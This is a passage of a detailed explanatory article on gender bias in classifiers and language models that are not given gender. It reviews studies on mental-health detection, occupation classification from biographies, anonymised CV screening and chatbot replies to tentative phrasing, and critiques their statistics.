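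The classifiers received a list of features for each person, such as how often the person used first-person pronouns or words for sadness, how much they tweeted at night, and how many followers they had.

### Gender was one of the inputs

That list also included age and gender, so the case is not strictly gender-blind. Gender ranked seventh in importance among ten types of feature. The researchers did not repeat the same test without gender, but two of their other experiments come close to doing so.

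In the first, they trained separate models for men and women. Each model's training data then came from only one gender, so gender could not influence the answer, but the gap widened. For one type of neural network, the difference in the reported miss rates grew by up to 500%, and accuracy was 91.3% for men and 84.4% for women. Adding men's data to the training set improved the results for women, much as reviews by the other gender helped Thelwall's classifiers.

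In the second, they trained models on only the most useful features for each gender. Gender was probably not among those features, since it can't help tell one woman from another or one man from another. The models were still more accurate for men every time.

The gap therefore doesn't seem to depend on the gender column. Deleting that column would still leave information about gender in the model's input, because the features include a score for each user's interest in "feminine" topics.

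Some features mattered for both genders, especially first-person singular pronouns and the proportion of tweets about anorexia. Biological processes and suicide risk factors mattered more for identifying men with signs of anorexia, while age, emotions and personal concerns mattered more for identifying women.

### Do the published rates count missed cases?

All classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cases and on controls) above 87% and an overall miss rate between 4% and 6%. Solans Noguero and colleagues write that most models had about twice the miss rate for women, yet the rates in their abstract differ by a factor of 16. Missing one man out of 50 would give a rate of 2%, so the 0.5% reported for men corresponds to less than one missed man. That figure could be an average over several classifiers, but there is a simpler explanation.

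The evidence for this comes from the results of their attempts to correct a logistic regression with three methods. The disparate impact remover changes the features so that their distributions are more alike for men and women. Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others, and calibrated equalized odds adjusts the trained model's predictions.

| Method | "False negative rate", women and men | Accuracy, women and men | F1, women and men |
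|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6%, 1.2% | 79.3%, 94.8% | 0.820, 0.968 |
| Disparate impact remover | 15.4%, 1.7% | 79.3%, 94.1% | 0.816, 0.963 |
| Reweighting | 11.1%, 4.0% | 79.7%, 93.2% | 0.827, 0.956 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 13.6%, 1.2% | 79.3%, 94.8% | 0.820, 0.968 |

Taken at face value, the findings show that reweighting helped women a little but made results worse for men, the disparate impact remover made both rates worse, and calibrated equalized odds changed nothing.

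But the columns do not fit together. An accuracy of 94.8% means about 11.4 errors among the 219 men. If the model missed 1.2% of the 50 men with signs of anorexia, it found 49.4 of them, and its F1 score should be

$$\frac{2\times 49.4}{2\times 49.4+11.4}\approx 0.90.$$

The published score is 0.968. Suppose instead that the 1.2% refers to the 169 male controls, so that the model wrongly flagged two of them and recognised the other 167. Its F1 score for recognising controls is then

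$$\frac{2\times 167}{2\times 167+11.4}\approx 0.967.$$

The same assumption reproduces every F1 score in the table to within 0.003. The table's caption labels the accuracy figures as balanced accuracy, but neither reading fits as well under that definition. The most likely explanation is that the software treated "control" as the positive class. If so, these "false negatives" are controls whom the model wrongly flagged as having anorexia.

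The effect of reweighting supports this. The standard method gives each man with signs of anorexia about twice the weight of each woman with them, which should make the model less likely to flag women and more likely to flag men. The false alarm rate should then fall for women and rise for men, as it does in the published results. The miss rate should rise for women and fall for men.

On this reading, the uncorrected model missed about 29% of the women with signs of anorexia and 19% of the men. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the female controls and 1% of the male controls. Reweighting would have widened the gap in miss rates from 11 percentage points to 15, while the disparate impact remover would have narrowed it to 7.

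Whether the published labels are right or wrong, the model made more errors of both kinds, misses and false alarms, for women, but the strength of the evidence differs. If the labels are right, the model missed about 17 women and one man, and one more missed man would make the difference statistically insignificant. If they are wrong, it missed about 37 women and nine men, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in seven. The gap in false alarms, about 21 women and two men, would then be much too large to be due to chance.

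### Why having more cases did not protect women

The share of cases within each gender affects how readily a model should flag someone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after reading the tweets}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{tweets}\mid\text{case})}{P(\text{tweets}\mid\text{control})}.$$

In this sample, the odds that a user has anorexia, before reading any tweets, are 127 to 157 (0.81) for a woman and 50 to 169 (0.30) for a man. For anorexia to be more likely than not, a woman's tweets must be over 1.24 times as typical of cases as of controls, compared with about 3.4 times for a man's. A model that knows or can infer gender should therefore miss fewer women with anorexia and wrongly flag more women without it.

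This could explain many of the false alarms, but it makes a higher miss rate for women harder to explain. If a model makes more errors of both kinds on women, the female cases and controls must be harder to tell apart.

Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest this is because women may talk about diets and food whether or not they have an eating disorder, while men rarely do, so such talk is a clearer sign in a man. The annotators' work gives this some support. Four of the five did better on men's tweets, measured against the group's final labels, and pairs of annotators agreed slightly more about men (an average score of 0.84, versus 0.81 for women).

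The choice of controls may also have made women harder to classify. Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues found significantly more men among the random controls than among the focused ones, but no significant difference for women. Female controls were therefore probably more likely than male ones to have been selected for using words related to anorexia. Separate error rates for focused and random controls would show how much of the gap comes from this.

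In the published results, the models did better on men despite having fewer of them. These results contradict a recent review, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, in which Cho (2026) writes that detection also failed for men because there were too few male cases to learn from.

### How many of the 50 men were men?

Twitter does not display gender, so Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues used software that infers it from profile pictures and descriptions. The software was 84% accurate on average in a check of up to 50 users per group. It did not use the tweets, so gender was not inferred from the same writing that was being tested. But its mistakes matter most where one gender greatly outnumbers the other.

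Suppose it mislabels 16% of women and 16% of men. If $M$ of the 177 people with signs of anorexia are really men, the number it labels as men is

$$0.84M+0.16(177-M)=50,$$

which gives $M\approx 32$. Only 27 of the 50 "men" would then be men, and the other 23 would be women. The controls have nearly equal numbers of each gender, so only about 25 of the 169 male controls would be women. The real error rate for individuals may be lower, since the check also covered organisations. Even so, the study's findings about men with anorexia rest on a small group that may include many women.

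### Depression on Twitter: the worst-served group changes

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, left gender and race out of their classifiers' inputs. They used two Twitter datasets, each containing users who had publicly mentioned a depression diagnosis and a control group. CLPsych has 475 depressed users and 475 controls, while Multitask has 1,400 of each and includes some of the same people. In CLPsych, the controls were matched to the depressed users by inferred age and gender, so depression should be about equally common among the men and women in the sample. A model then gains little by guessing gender, unlike in the anorexia data.

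These are the average F1 scores, including a version of Multitask in which Aguirre and colleagues balanced the groups evenly:

| | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

There is hardly any gender gap among white users. Women of colour have the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask, where men of colour have the lowest. A stable difference between men's and women's writing would not reverse between datasets. People of colour were scarce in both datasets, and CLPsych's training data contained no Hispanic or Latino men, so a few unusual users could have had a large influence. The published margins of error are small (0.013 for women of colour in CLPsych), but they come from resampling the users in the training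 data, not those in the test data.

When Aguirre and colleagues trained models on equal numbers from each group, the models still made more errors on people of colour, so scarcity does not fully explain the gap. Balancing Multitask narrowed the gap, but mainly by lowering the other groups' scores. Men of colour gained 0.03, while each other group lost between 0.09 and 0.15.

Some signs of depression may also be less useful for some groups. Earlier research found that depressed users write "I" and other first-person pronouns more often. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in CLPsych or among men of colour in Multitask. This fits the low scores for two of these groups, but men of colour in CLPsych scored 0.76 even though their pronoun use showed no difference.

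The study also relies on inferred demographics, this time from the tweets themselves. Men were under-represented in both datasets by this method, but over-represented when the researchers used names instead for part of CLPsych.

### Language models and clinical interviews

Newer audits have tested language models on interview transcripts. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five models transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences and asked whether each person had a particular disorder. The instructions did not mention gender. The correct answers came from separate diagnostic interviews.

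All five models were more accurate on men when screening for depression. GPT-4.1 Mini, the most accurate overall, classified 91% of the men and 82% of the women correctly. But accuracy depends heavily on how common a disorder is. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4.1 Mini. A US survey that Aguirre and colleagues cite found depression 1.89 times as common in women as in men. At that ratio, about 10% of the men and 19% of the women in the interviews would have depression. Always answering "no" would then be right for 90% of the men and 81% of the women, nearly the same gap as GPT-4.1 Mini's.

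The results for anxiety support the same interpretation. Four models were more accurate on men, by up to 16 percentage points, but GPT-4o Mini was slightly more accurate on women (51% compared with 47%). It misclassified about half of all participants, although only 27% had an anxiety disorder, so many of its errors must have been false alarms. A model that flags too many people is less accurate in the group with fewer cases, while one that flags too few is more accurate there. If anxiety was more common among the women, this could explain why the gap reversed. Zhu and colleagues do not report miss rates by gender, so it is unclear whether the models missed cases more often in women.

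When GPT-4.1 Mini missed an anxiety disorder, its written explanation tended to mention more symptoms, but also more signs of coping and support, than when it detected one. If men and women differ in how much they talk about coping, the model could miss the disorder more often in one gender even when both describe the same symptoms.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, reported lower detection rates for men than for women. They used transcripts from 186 people and a standard questionnaire to determine who was depressed. A model they trained on the transcripts found 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. GPT-4o-mini, given one worked example, found 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men. Its published balanced accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged more of the men who were not depressed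 (36%) than of the women who were not depressed (23%), so a general tendency to flag women more readily cannot explain its lower detection rate for men.

However, only 19 of the men were depressed, so GPT-4o-mini's seven-point difference in detection corresponds to little more than one man. Junias and colleagues report a highly significant difference in balanced accuracy, but their test treats 20 repeated runs on largely the same people as independent observations.

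Their corrections also had drawbacks. Training the first model to reduce its error on the gender it served worst raised detection to 82% for women and 73% for men, but judging by the published scores, false alarms also rose, from about 8% to 35% for women and from 5% to 32% for men. Telling GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally and avoid stereotypes, and giving it a list of linguistic signs of depression, narrowed its detection gap from seven points to three. Giving it three worked examples instead of one, without those instructions, brought detection to 71% for women and 73% for men, but almost entirely because it found fewer of the depressed women.

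## Biographies and CVs with names and pronouns removed

The anorexia classifiers had gender among their inputs, and the researchers never ran the same test without it. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Bias in Bios*. They trained classifiers to guess people's occupations from their online biographies, once with names and pronouns in the text and once without. Deleting those words made the error gaps smaller but did not remove them.

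### How a proxy replaces a pronoun

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon. The training data contain equal numbers of each, and 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. If all the women's biographies contain "she" and none of the men's do, the word appears in six times as many nurses' biographies as surgeons', so it is strong evidence for "nurse".

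Suppose also that "husband" appears in 5% of women's biographies and 0.5% of men's, whatever their occupation. While the pronouns are there, "husband" adds nothing, because a woman who mentions one is no more likely to be a nurse than any other woman. Once the pronouns are gone, what matters is how often the word appears in each occupation:

$$\text{nurses: }0.90\times 5\%+0.10\times 0.5\%=4.55\%$$

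$$\text{surgeons: }0.15\times 5\%+0.85\times 0.5\%\approx 1.18\%$$

The word "husband" didn't help distinguish nurses from surgeons when the pronouns were present, but with the pronouns deleted, it makes "nurse" almost four times as likely relative to "surgeon". A classifier trained on this text will learn to use the word as a proxy for gender, and will then misclassify more female surgeons who mention a husband as nurses.

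### Nearly 400,000 biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most common occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies in English, including 118,400 of professors and 1,406 of rappers.

The researchers took the correct answer from each biography's first sentence, so they needed no annotators, and gave the classifiers only the rest of the text. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, as Orgad and Belinkov later did when they tested their BLIND method on the same biographies.

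For the version without explicit signs of gender, the team deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". They left in words such as "mother" and "husband".

The team compared three ways of representing a text. A bag of words records only which words occur. Word embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and the classifier uses the average of these lists. A recurrent neural network processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards, and weights each one by its importance to the answer.

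For each occupation, the researchers subtracted the true positive rate for men from the rate for women. With names and pronouns in the text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. They then calculated the correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each occupation:

| Representation | Names and pronouns kept | Names and pronouns removed |
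|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A positive correlation means that the classifiers tended to do better on women in occupations with many women, and on men in occupations with many men. The correlation measures how consistent this pattern is, not how large the gaps are. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but that some gaps remained very large.

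### What is left after the deletion

The remaining text still contained some information about gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, one classifier predicted the person's gender correctly 65.5% of the time and another 68.2%. The words that most influenced the second classifier's predictions were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

The occupation classifiers seem to have used these words as proxies for gender. The neural network trained without names and pronouns gave "women" more weight in every occupation than the network trained with them did, as expected from the example of "husband". But the word also had some weight in occupations with little or no gap, so using a proxy doesn't always produce unequal errors.

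Proxies for gender may not explain the whole error gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisations. A classifier trained mostly on male surgeons might learn the vocabulary of the specialities that men choose, and then fail to identify women in other specialities as surgeons, even if it had no way of guessing their gender.

A later experiment on the same biographies supports this. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, weighted the training data so that men and women counted equally within every occupation. A word that signals only gender was then equally common in every occupation, so it no longer helped to predict them. Yet typical gaps of 6 to 11 percentage points remained, depending on the representation. Chance probably contributed to the gaps, since the rarest occupation had only about 350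 biographies in the test set, but the result suggests that proxies were not the only cause.

### How an error gap can deepen an imbalance

Suppose a recruiter uses such a classifier to find surgeons. Let $\pi$ be the share of surgeons who are women, and let $t_w$ and $t_m$ be the shares of female and male surgeons that the classifier recognises. Among the surgeons it recognises, the share of women is

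$$\pi'=\frac{\pi t_w}{\pi t_w+(1-\pi)t_m}.$$

Dividing this by the men's share gives

$$\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t_w}{t_m}.$$

The classifier therefore multiplies the ratio of women to men by $t_w/t_m$. If women are already the minority and the classifier recognises them less often, the imbalance grows.

In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. With the bag-of-words classifier's rates of 54.5% and 71%, the share of women among the recognised surgeons is

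$$\frac{0.146\times 0.545}{0.146\times 0.545+0.854\times 0.71}\approx 11.6\%.$$

These rates come from the version with names and pronouns. If deleting them changed the rates to, say, 65% for women and 70% for men, the women's share would fall only to 13.7%.

The effect compounds if each round of selection draws only on the people recognised in the previous round. At the original rates, women's share would fall to about 4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds and let the gap change with the imbalance, so that a shrinking minority became harder to recognise.

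This is an extreme case, because people can enter an occupation without a classifier finding their biography. The calculation also counts only correct answers. A recruiter would also see some people wrongly labelled as surgeons, and their gender would affect the balance of the list.

### Social norm bias

A developer who knows everyone's gender can close the gap by setting a lower threshold for women. For example, the score required to classify someone as a surgeon might normally be 0.5, but only 0.4 for a woman. Cheng and colleagues found that this can leave another bias, which they call social norm bias. In mostly male occupations, the classifier still favours women whose biographies resemble men's.

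The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a biography had originally used "she" or "he". They weighted the data so that this model could not succeed just by recognising typically male or female occupations. It was right 68% of the time, and they used its estimated probability of "she" as a score for how closely a biography followed feminine norms. As a check, they compared the model's word weights with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine 600 words seemed, and found a correlation of 0.68.

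They then took only the women in each occupation and correlated their femininity scores with the occupation classifier's scores. A negative correlation among female surgeons, for example, would mean that the classifier gave higher scores to those with more masculine biographies. Finally, they compared the 28 correlations with the share of women in each occupation. A high result means that the classifier tends to give higher scores to masculine biographies in occupations with more men, and to feminine ones in occupations with more women.

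Changing the thresholds eliminated the gap in true positive rates but did not affect this measure. Suppose four female surgeons have scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, and the two highest scores belong to the women with the most masculine biographies. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 adds the third woman, but the first two still rank above her.

Some of the words associated with men may be perfectly good evidence of an occupation. "Computer" is slightly masculine in these biographies, but it is also a sensible clue that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with femininity scores based only on words that were not typical of the occupation. These are the results after the threshold correction:

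| Occupation classifier | Femininity score from all words | Femininity score without occupation words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Much of the association remains for the two simpler classifiers but disappears for BERT, the most advanced of the three, so BERT may have been responding mainly to words legitimately connected to the job. The figures measure only how consistently the bias follows the gender balance of occupations, not how many women a classifier would miss because of it.

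### Recovering gender from CVs

CVs are more standardised than biographies and seldom contain pronouns, but they still carry information about gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight US technology firms. The firms' records included each applicant's self-reported gender.

Men and women often apply for different jobs, which would make their CVs easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore paired each man's CV, where they could, with a woman's CV with the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and nearly the same amount of experience. This produced 348,000 matched CVs, half from each gender.

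They then removed more and more information and measured how well a classifier could still recognise gender. The score below is the probability that the classifier rates a random man's CV as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's CV. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

| Removed from the matched CVs | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
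| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gender words, such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural network | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most gendered features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most gendered features | BigBird | 0.54 |

The 0.82 is a little too high as a measure of implicit cues, because the clean-up missed some explicit ones. The words most useful to BigBird included "his", "actress", "mom" and "lady", but also "ballet", "forklift" and "intramural", which don't state anyone's gender.

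The last two scores are probably too low. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, so they tested whether a classifier could still predict gender without the clues it had learned to use. A new classifier trained on the shortened CVs might have learned to use others.

They also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance held up until the gender score fell to about 0.7, then began to decline. Performance was measured as agreement with past recruiters, so some of the decline could come from the model no longer reproducing their biases.

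*Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 6.9 million Chinese CVs. Using only applicants' summaries of their work experience, the model identified gender correctly 80% of the time. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers balanced the men and women by occupation, degree and age. Much of the information about gender therefore remained after balancing, although men and women with the same occupation may still have done different work.

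Gender was also harder to predict for applicants with more education. Predictions were most accurate for social media posts and least accurate for scientific abstracts. Qu and colleagues suggest that applicants could make their gender less apparent by using more standardised CV templates.

### Recoverable information and actual decisions

These results come from models that researchers trained specifically to predict gender, so they don't show that any hiring decision used it. Training encourages a screening model to use the same clues only if they help predict its training labels, such as past hiring decisions.

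Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of gender bias in a model that was not explicitly given gender. Parasurama and Sedoc, citing a 2018 Reuters report, write that it learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get the job and then rated men's CVs higher. The CVs still contained clues to gender, such as the words "executed" and "captured", which were more common in men's CVs.

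A model can also recognise a group and treat it almost the same as others. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight language models on 620 invented Australian CVs that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background through activities and interests. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. When they scored the applicants for a job, any shared difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The study did not cover gender, but it shows why testing whether a model can recognise a group cannot replace testing its decisions about that group.

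The design of a test can easily create a bias. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two CVs, one group appeared to be selected only 39% as often as another. The difference disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

### Language models reading anonymised CVs

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of gender in anonymised CVs. They had a language model write a suitable CV for each of 100 real job advertisements from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each CV, keeping qualifications and experience the same but adding different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups. For example, "building custom PCs" suggested a man and "baking pastries" a woman.

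All the models tested for gender recognition did very well, with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980. For Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were no help (0.474). Adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering raised it to 0.861, and hobbies raised it to 0.980.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score every CV from 1 to 100. For each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, they counted the jobs in which at least one CV with that combination received the top score. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight, but ethnicity made a bigger difference than gender.

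The result was less consistent when the models compared each CV with a version that had no activities or hobbies. Chinese and Caucasian men did better than women from the same groups, but Indian and Malay men did worse.

These differences may be small in practice. On average, 6 to 7 percentage points separated the best of the eight groups from the worst. Counting top scores also exaggerates small differences, since a CV that scores 91 instead of 92 can drop out of the count.

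It is also unclear whether the models were responding to gender or to the hobbies themselves. An employer might reasonably think that someone who builds computers as a hobby has useful skills for a technical job. Tan and colleagues addressed this problem for ethnicity by repeating the comparison with CVs that differed only in the languages listed, but this method doesn't work for gender because languages don't reveal it.

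Another of their results suggests that the type of job matters. In the comparisons with the plain CV, Chinese men came first for 15 of the 18 models in occupations with a balanced workforce, but for only 4 in occupations with mostly women. The models could have been matching jobs to hobbies or to gender. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare male and female hobbies that people rate as equally relevant to the job.

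In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated wording from explicit gender more directly. They gave four models 300 CVs. Each CV had a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns, and either stereotypically male wording ("decisive", "technical lead") or stereotypically female wording ("empathetic", "people manager"). Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and estimated a salary in each role.

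With the name and pronouns held constant, the male wording raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. Removing names would therefore have left much of the difference. But a technical lead and a people manager do different work, so part of the wording effect could reflect the jobs described.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs, that telling them to be neutral made no meaningful difference, and that removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. This seems to offer only limited support for removing names from real CVs. The study put men's and women's names on matched versions of the same CVs, so the models had little else to distinguish them by, whereas real men and women also write their CVs differently.

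Language models can themselves add proxies for gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, each paired with both men's and women's names. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier still correctly identified the gender suggested by the deleted name for 82.5% of the CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

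The strongest clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for "specialist" that the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered equivalent. The clean-up merged the male and female forms of that equivalent but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the difference remained. If an applicant gives a chatbot their name, the CV it writes may therefore still hint at their gender after an employer anonymises it. Leininger and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of discrimination.

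### Neutral rules in employment law

Both US and EU law can prohibit a hiring practice that never mentions gender. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, if a practice disproportionately excludes one gender, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less unequal results. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these "disparate impact" cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal the statute, which also allows applicants to sue. In the EU, Directive 2006/54 prohibits "indirect discrimination", in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Leininger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also classifies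 hiring systems as high-risk. Removing names and pronouns is therefore not a complete defence in either system, although neither requires a hiring tool to have exactly equal error rates for men and women.

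## Chatbot replies to phrasing more common among women

Job applicants can also use a language model, for example to write a cover letter. Researchers check whether the model writes a different letter when someone phrases the same request differently. They can't count errors as they would with a classifier, because there is no single correct cover letter. If a phrasing more common among women leads to worse letters, the model will serve women less well on average, even if it has no information about anyone's gender.

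Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested how chatbots reply to phrasing associated with women in requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They report that this phrasing led to "shorter, less sophisticated, and less formal" replies, while whether a name was a man's or a woman's made virtually no difference.

### Two versions of 427 requests

The researchers took 200 requests for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in a tentative and a direct version, using features that earlier research had linked to women and men, respectively.

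For the tentative version, GPT-4 had to add hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives, polite forms and pronouns, and use "we" in place of direct demands. For the direct version, it had to use short, assertive statements with more numbers and fewer qualifiers. One tentative request begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", while its direct counterpart begins "Write a cover letter for a UK Tourist Visa for an Indian visitor."

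Annotators compared 60 rewritten requests with the originals and judged that 57 asked for the same task. Three annotators also rated how realistic the requests seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37 and rewritten ones 3.84. Almost all of this gap came from the tentative rewrites, which averaged 3.35, while the direct ones averaged 4.33. Some of the effect that Van Koevering and Field attribute to women's phrasing could therefore be a reaction to unnatural text.

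Some rewrites also changed what the user wanted. One original request was for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter. Only the tentative version adds a request for the letter to sound "more engaging" and refers to the instructor as "her". An engaging letter may well be less formal. The word "her" also states a gender, so this pair is not a gender-blind comparison. Other pairs may have the same problem, because the instructions for the tentative version included using more pronouns such as "she" and "her".

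### Less formal, but no less polite

Van Koevering and Field gave the requests to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and a version of Gemma. The tentative requests led to simpler and less formal documents, with the strongest effects for emails and job applications. These are some of GPT-4's average scores:

| Measure | Document | Tentative request | Direct request | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Email | 60.2 | 63.1 | below 0.001 |
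| Formality | Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.002 |
| Formality | Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 | 0.24 |
| Clout | Email | 15.8 | 14.3 | 0.52 |
| Clout | Job application | 38.4 | 35.2 | 0.35 |
| Clout | Resignation letter | 47.7 | 40.1 | 0.29 |

The formality score rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. For example, replacing one pronoun with a noun in every hundred words raises the score by one point, so the difference for emails is equivalent to about three such replacements per hundred words.

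Neither clout (the number of confident words compared with the number of tentative ones) nor politeness differed significantly for any type of document. The 27 resignation letters were too few to rule out a modest effect of any kind.

### Does the model copy the user's style?

A model might write a simpler letter just because the request was simpler. To test this, Van Koevering and Field checked how well a request's complexity predicted the reply's. For emails, the average word length in the request explained only 0.3% of the variation in the reply. For job applications, the request's readability explained 25% of the variation in the reply's readability, so the request's complexity could matter much more there.

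The researchers also counted how often the tentative features reappeared in the replies. Emails written for tentative requests averaged 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for direct requests. In job applications, all four features they counted were more common after tentative requests, although tag questions were still extremely rare. In resignation letters, none of the features was significantly more common after tentative requests.

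Van Koevering and Field report that the differences between replies remained after they controlled for the complexity of the requests and the features that carried over. Those controls don't cover added content, such as the instruction to sound engaging. Length is another possible cause. In the three examples they published, the tentative request is about two to four times as long as the direct one, and longer requests tended to receive shorter documents. That correlation could come from the extra words or from the tentative style. Testing direct requests padded to the same length would help separate these explanations.

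### Names made no measurable difference

In a further experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a name to each request. They used the ten most common names for men and for women in the 1990 US census, and combined both kinds of name with both kinds of phrasing. The averages below combine the published results for each phrasing and each kind of name:

| Measure | Tentative | Direct | Woman's name | Man's name |
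|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: words | 201 | 212 | 202 | 211 |
| Email: school grade level | 9.58 | 9.93 | 9.75 | 9.76 |
| Job application: words | 284 | 284 | 283 | 285 |
| Job application: school grade level | 13.28 | 13.73 | 13.54 | 13.47 |

The researchers compared six measures of length and complexity for each of the three document types. Phrasing had a significant effect in seven of the 18 comparisons, all involving emails or job applications. Names had no significant effect in any of them. Phrasing did not significantly affect length in this experiment, so the finding that tentative requests lead to shorter replies is less certain than the finding about complexity.

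The effects on complexity are small in practical terms. The grade level and a related measure, the Flesch reading ease score, both depend only on the average number of words per sentence, $s$, and syllables per word, $y$:

$$\text{reading ease}=206.835-1.015s-84.6y$$

$$\text{grade level}=0.39s+11.8y-15.59$$

For job applications, reading ease averaged 34.2 after tentative requests and 30.7 after direct ones. Solving the two equations for the differences shows that the letters for direct requests had about one more syllable per 22 words and slightly shorter sentences.

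A slightly more readable letter is not necessarily worse. The only evidence about the impression the documents make is a partial test in which GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own documents. It rated the author of the document written in response to the direct request as more competent in 25 pairs and the other author in 11, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. GPT-4 had also rewritten the requests, so its preferences could have influenced every stage. Ratings from recruiters would be far more useful.

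The absence of a name effect is consistent with other research. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared replies to users with female-sounding and male-sounding names and found splits close to 50–50; for example, replies to female-sounding names were more concise 51.6% of the time. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) tested questions with male and female attributes and found no clear average difference in the information content of the answers. However, the share of questions with a significant difference ranged from about 1% to 38%, depending on the topic and model.

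If tentative phrasing worked by making the model treat the user as a woman, a woman's name should have a similar effect. In the name experiment it had none, so the models were probably responding to the phrasing itself. A model can do this without any concept of gender, and a man who writes tentatively will get the same kind of reply as a woman who does. But a sign-off name is a weak test, because the model may treat it only as text to put at the end of a letter.

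### Probes and patches inside a small model

Van Koevering and Field also examined how Llama 3.2 3B represents phrasing and names internally. The model processes text in 28 successive layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as 3,072 numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over each request and used the averages to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of numbers inside the model.

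Both probes were most accurate at layer 5. There, the phrasing probe distinguished tentative from direct requests with an accuracy of 0.988, and the name probe distinguished men's names from women's with an accuracy of 0.717. Guessing would give 0.5.

The accuracy for phrasing is unsurprising. Tentative email requests contained nine hedges on average and direct ones about three, so even a program that counted hedges should do fairly well. The comparison with names is also uneven, because hedges occur throughout a tentative request while a name takes up only one or two positions. Averaging over the whole request therefore dilutes the name's signal. Probing at the name's position would be fairer.

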